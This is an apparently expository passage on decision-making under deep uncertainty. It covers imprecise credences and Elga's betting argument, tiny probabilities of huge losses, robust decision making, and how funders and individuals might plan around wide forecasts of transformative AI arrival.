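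The table compares the treatments. Where a rule acts as if p had a particular value, the table shows that value, which can be compared with the threshold of 0.2%:

| Treatment | Upper limit of 10% | Upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform prior, median | 0.03%: don't act | 0.01%: don't act |
| Log-uniform prior, mean | 0.87%: act | 0.11%: don't act |
| Minimax regret | 5%: act | 0.5%: act |
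| Maximin | 10%: act | 1%: act |
| Permissive rule | Either | Either |
| Sensitivity analysis alone | Act if p is above 0.2% | Act if p is above 0.2% |
| No number, supporters must prove their case | Don't act | Don't act |
| No number, opponents must prove their case | Act | Act |

The recommended action differs between the two columns only under expected value. It would change at an upper limit of 0.4% under minimax regret and 0.2% under maximin. The rules that don't weight the possibilities are therefore more stable here, but only because they take no account of how little credence the high values might deserve.

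### Should credences be sharp?

Elga uses the toothpaste example to present a view that he rejects. He argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences, because no rule for acting on a range is acceptable. He asks you to consider two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

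Suppose bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. You know that someone will offer you A and then immediately B, and that you'll learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Anyone with a single credence in H will want at least one of the bets, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But suppose your credence covers the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%, so if you apply maximin to each bet separately, you refuse both. A permissive rule also allows you to refuse both.

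Stricter rules avoid that result but have drawbacks. One such rule treats every range as if it were its midpoint, here 45%, so a person following it would accept both bets. Elga objects that this removes the reason for having a range, because insisting that a $100 bet on toothpaste is worth exactly $45 is just as odd as insisting that the chance of toothpaste is exactly 45%. The objection also applies to minimax regret, which gives the same answers as the midpoint rule for simple bets like these.

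Elga also considers rules that link one choice to the next. Under one rule, refusing A narrows your range to 60–80%, so you then accept B. He objects that putting on a raincoat could then make you more confident of rain, although the choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Under another rule, refusing A commits you to accepting B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, she faces the same possible gains and losses whether she has refused A or never heard of it, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse B in one case and not in the other. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not.

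Several philosophers have replied to Elga. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) also disputes that Elga has established his case. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that the problem goes away if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, so that a belief may have no exact strength, just as a hill has no exact edge.

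Under maximin, you can avoid refusing both bets simply by thinking ahead and judging whole outcomes instead of single bets. If you have already taken A, adding B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5, so you will take B. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Since $5 is better than nothing, you take A and then B, without having to change your beliefs or keep a promise to yourself. Thinking ahead doesn't solve the problem for the permissive rules, which still let someone who has refused A refuse B too.

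Elga concedes that maximin might suit agents that aren't perfectly rational, which include every government. He also doesn't claim that evidence always supports just one credence, so two people could have different exact credences in the same claim and both be rational. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help in choosing between an upper limit of 1% and one of 10%. A government weighing the views of several reasonable advisers will still face a set of probabilities, although each adviser has only one.

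If people trying to do the most good have a wide enough range of credences about an action's distant effects, a permissive rule may allow every option, leaving them no impartial reason to prefer any. A forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses this worry on the ground that credences should be exact.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

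One problem with expected value is that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Suppose an analyst adds a one-in-a-billion chance that the government's loss would be a trillion times larger than $1 billion. If the measure halves that chance too, its expected benefit rises from $4.3 million to about $500 billion. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, but choosing one over the other would change the expected benefit about a thousandfold.

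The same thing can happen gradually. If a loss ten times as large is always one-eighth as likely, each order of magnitude adds 1.25 times as much to the expected loss as the one before. The total then depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst included. If a loss ten times as large is always one-twelfth as likely, each order of magnitude adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. A small change in an uncertain rate can therefore determine whether the total has a limit.

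Setting a limit on the loss helps. People can't lose more money than the world contains. If everything they own is worth about $500 trillion, halving a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it all is worth only $250,000. For human lives, the limit depends on whose lives count. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), in its summary of an interview with the philosopher, equates a 1% chance of extinction with roughly 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-ten-billion chance is less than one expected death. But someone who also counted 100 trillion future people would get 10,000, and there may be no clear limit on how many people could live in the future.

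People routinely insure themselves against events less likely than Ord's 1%, and the worry about expected value is much weaker at that level than at one in a billion. Small risks can add up, so ignoring all probabilities below a cutoff such as one in a million, as some people would like to do, can go wrong. Ten thousand independent dangers with a probability of one in a million each make a total risk of about 1%, and a government that ignored each of them would ignore the total. Replacing expected value with maximin makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse, because maximin gives a remote disaster in the set the same influence as a likely one.

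### Testing plans against many futures

Engineers and policy analysts have developed a more practical approach, robust decision making, that avoids choosing one prior. Lempert and Popper, analysts at the research institute RAND, describe how it grew out of difficulties they had in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. They call an action robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and instead uses computers to test plans against a very large number of possible futures.

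Analysts test a plan against these futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. The US Bureau of Reclamation used this method with RAND in its 2012 study of the Colorado River Basin. The analysts tested the existing system against many combinations of river flow and demand, identified the conditions in which it would run short of water, and compared packages of conservation and new supply.

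Lempert's more recent work argues for using such methods more widely. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) applies robust decision making to climate policy. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised. He proposes that experts use several models and work out solutions with decision-makers and the public.

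The treaty on training computation discussed earlier is an AI example. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the treaty bans runs above 10²⁴, and the computation needed falls by between twofold and 200-fold a year. Governments want the treaty to work for five years. A fixed limit fails if the yearly fall is more than about 2.5-fold. Lowering the limit tenfold each year works up to a 25-fold fall, but if the fall is only twofold, the limit after five years would be 300,000 times lower than necessary and would stop a great deal of harmless research. Governments could instead measure the computation needed every year and reset the limit to 1% of it. If the measurements are accurate, this works up to a 100-fold fall and stops much less harmless research when progress is slow.

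| Limit | Works for yearly falls up to | Share of futures, spaced evenly in orders of magnitude | Share of futures, spaced evenly on an ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.5-fold | 5% | 0.3% |
| Lowered tenfold each year | 25-fold | 55% | 12% |
| Reset each year to 1% of the requirement | 100-fold | 85% | 49% |

The last two columns give the same ranking, and the search for weaknesses improved the plan without using probabilities. But an analyst who reports that a plan succeeds in 55% of futures has in effect used a log-uniform prior, and one who spaces the futures differently would report 12%. Governments also need probabilities to decide how much to spend to be safe in the remaining futures.

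Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine robust satisficing, the principle behind the method. Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. They discuss reasons for the principle from decision theory and voting theory, and use these to choose between different ways of stating it. If each future is treated as a voter that approves every plan that does well enough in it, the result depends on which futures are included.

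### Planning for AI without a date

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world also cover a very wide range, and many people reduce them to a single year. Toby Ord argues against this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned, and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He thinks people should respond to lasting expert disagreement with a wide distribution, because anyone with a narrow distribution must believe that many well-informed people have almost no chance of being right.

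Even people known for predicting that AI will arrive soon have wide distributions over when it will. Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. His distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

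Ord warns officials against treating this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he compares them to the leaders of a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, while others think it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, because there would be no time to build defenses. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes late. If the town planned for only one date, it would neglect one of these measures. Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since he expects that to happen only when the changes have already begun. The value of information is high in this case, but the information comes too late to use.

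He recommends that governments hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society will be less prepared. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose that a funder divides its money between work that helps if AI arrives within five years and work that helps if it arrives later. Each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of value, but that amount is three times as large for early arrival. If q is the probability of early arrival, the best share to spend on it is

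3q / (3q + 1 − q).

Ord puts q at about 20%, which gives a share of 43% for early arrival. A funder that planned on a single date would spend nothing on early arrival if that date were 2038 and everything on it if the date were 2028. The factor of three is invented, but any factor above one raises the share above 20%.

A similar comparison applies to a person choosing between a quick project and a slow one, such as writing a book, founding an organization or building up a research field. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have its full effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This is a small reduction if the book would do ten times as much good as anything quicker. Ord's own example of a slow project is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity.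 It has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that most people should still focus on early arrival. He argued that work aimed at it has more leverage, partly because fewer people are doing it and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also thought early arrival more likely, with a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research in under five years. That is a different event from Ord's, but it could also make a slow project obsolete. In the table, a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years. A quick project is worth 1 if AI arrives later and 3 if it arrives early, to allow for the extra leverage:

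| Chance of arrival within five years | Quick project | Slow project worth 2 | Slow project worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (planning on 2038) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 20% (Ord) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 100% (planning on 2028) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ord and Greenblatt would disagree about the slow project worth 2, but both should choose the one worth 10. Someone who planned for arrival in 2028 would reject both projects, and someone who planned for 2038 would accept both without noticing that one is a close call. Evidence since Ord's essay, such as METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, is a reason to move down the table, but the slow project worth 10 remains the better choice until the chance of early arrival passes 75%.

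Ord largely accepts Greenblatt's reasons but denies that they apply to everyone. A theorist may do better work on problems close at hand, while an official who could reach a senior post by 2035 should probably keep going. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. He wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period, with each person specializing in the one where they can do the most. Long-term plans should also allow for changes in the world. By 2035, other companies or governments may lead in AI, and mass unemployment could make voters demand restrictions that seem impossible now.

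He suspects that people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before the project was finished. In the interview, he says that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding this way. Minimax regret, a textbook rule that does consider regret, doesn't support them either. If AI arrives early, someone who chose the slow project worth 10 regrets missing the 3 they could have had from the quick one. If it arrives late, someone who chose the quick project regrets missing 9. The slow project has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favors it, as expected value does at Ord's and Greenblatt's probabilities. People who think only about finishing too late overlook the regret of choosing the quick project when AI arrives late. Maximin does favor the quick project, because its worst result is 1 instead of 0, and it would do so even if the chance of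 early arrival were one in a million.
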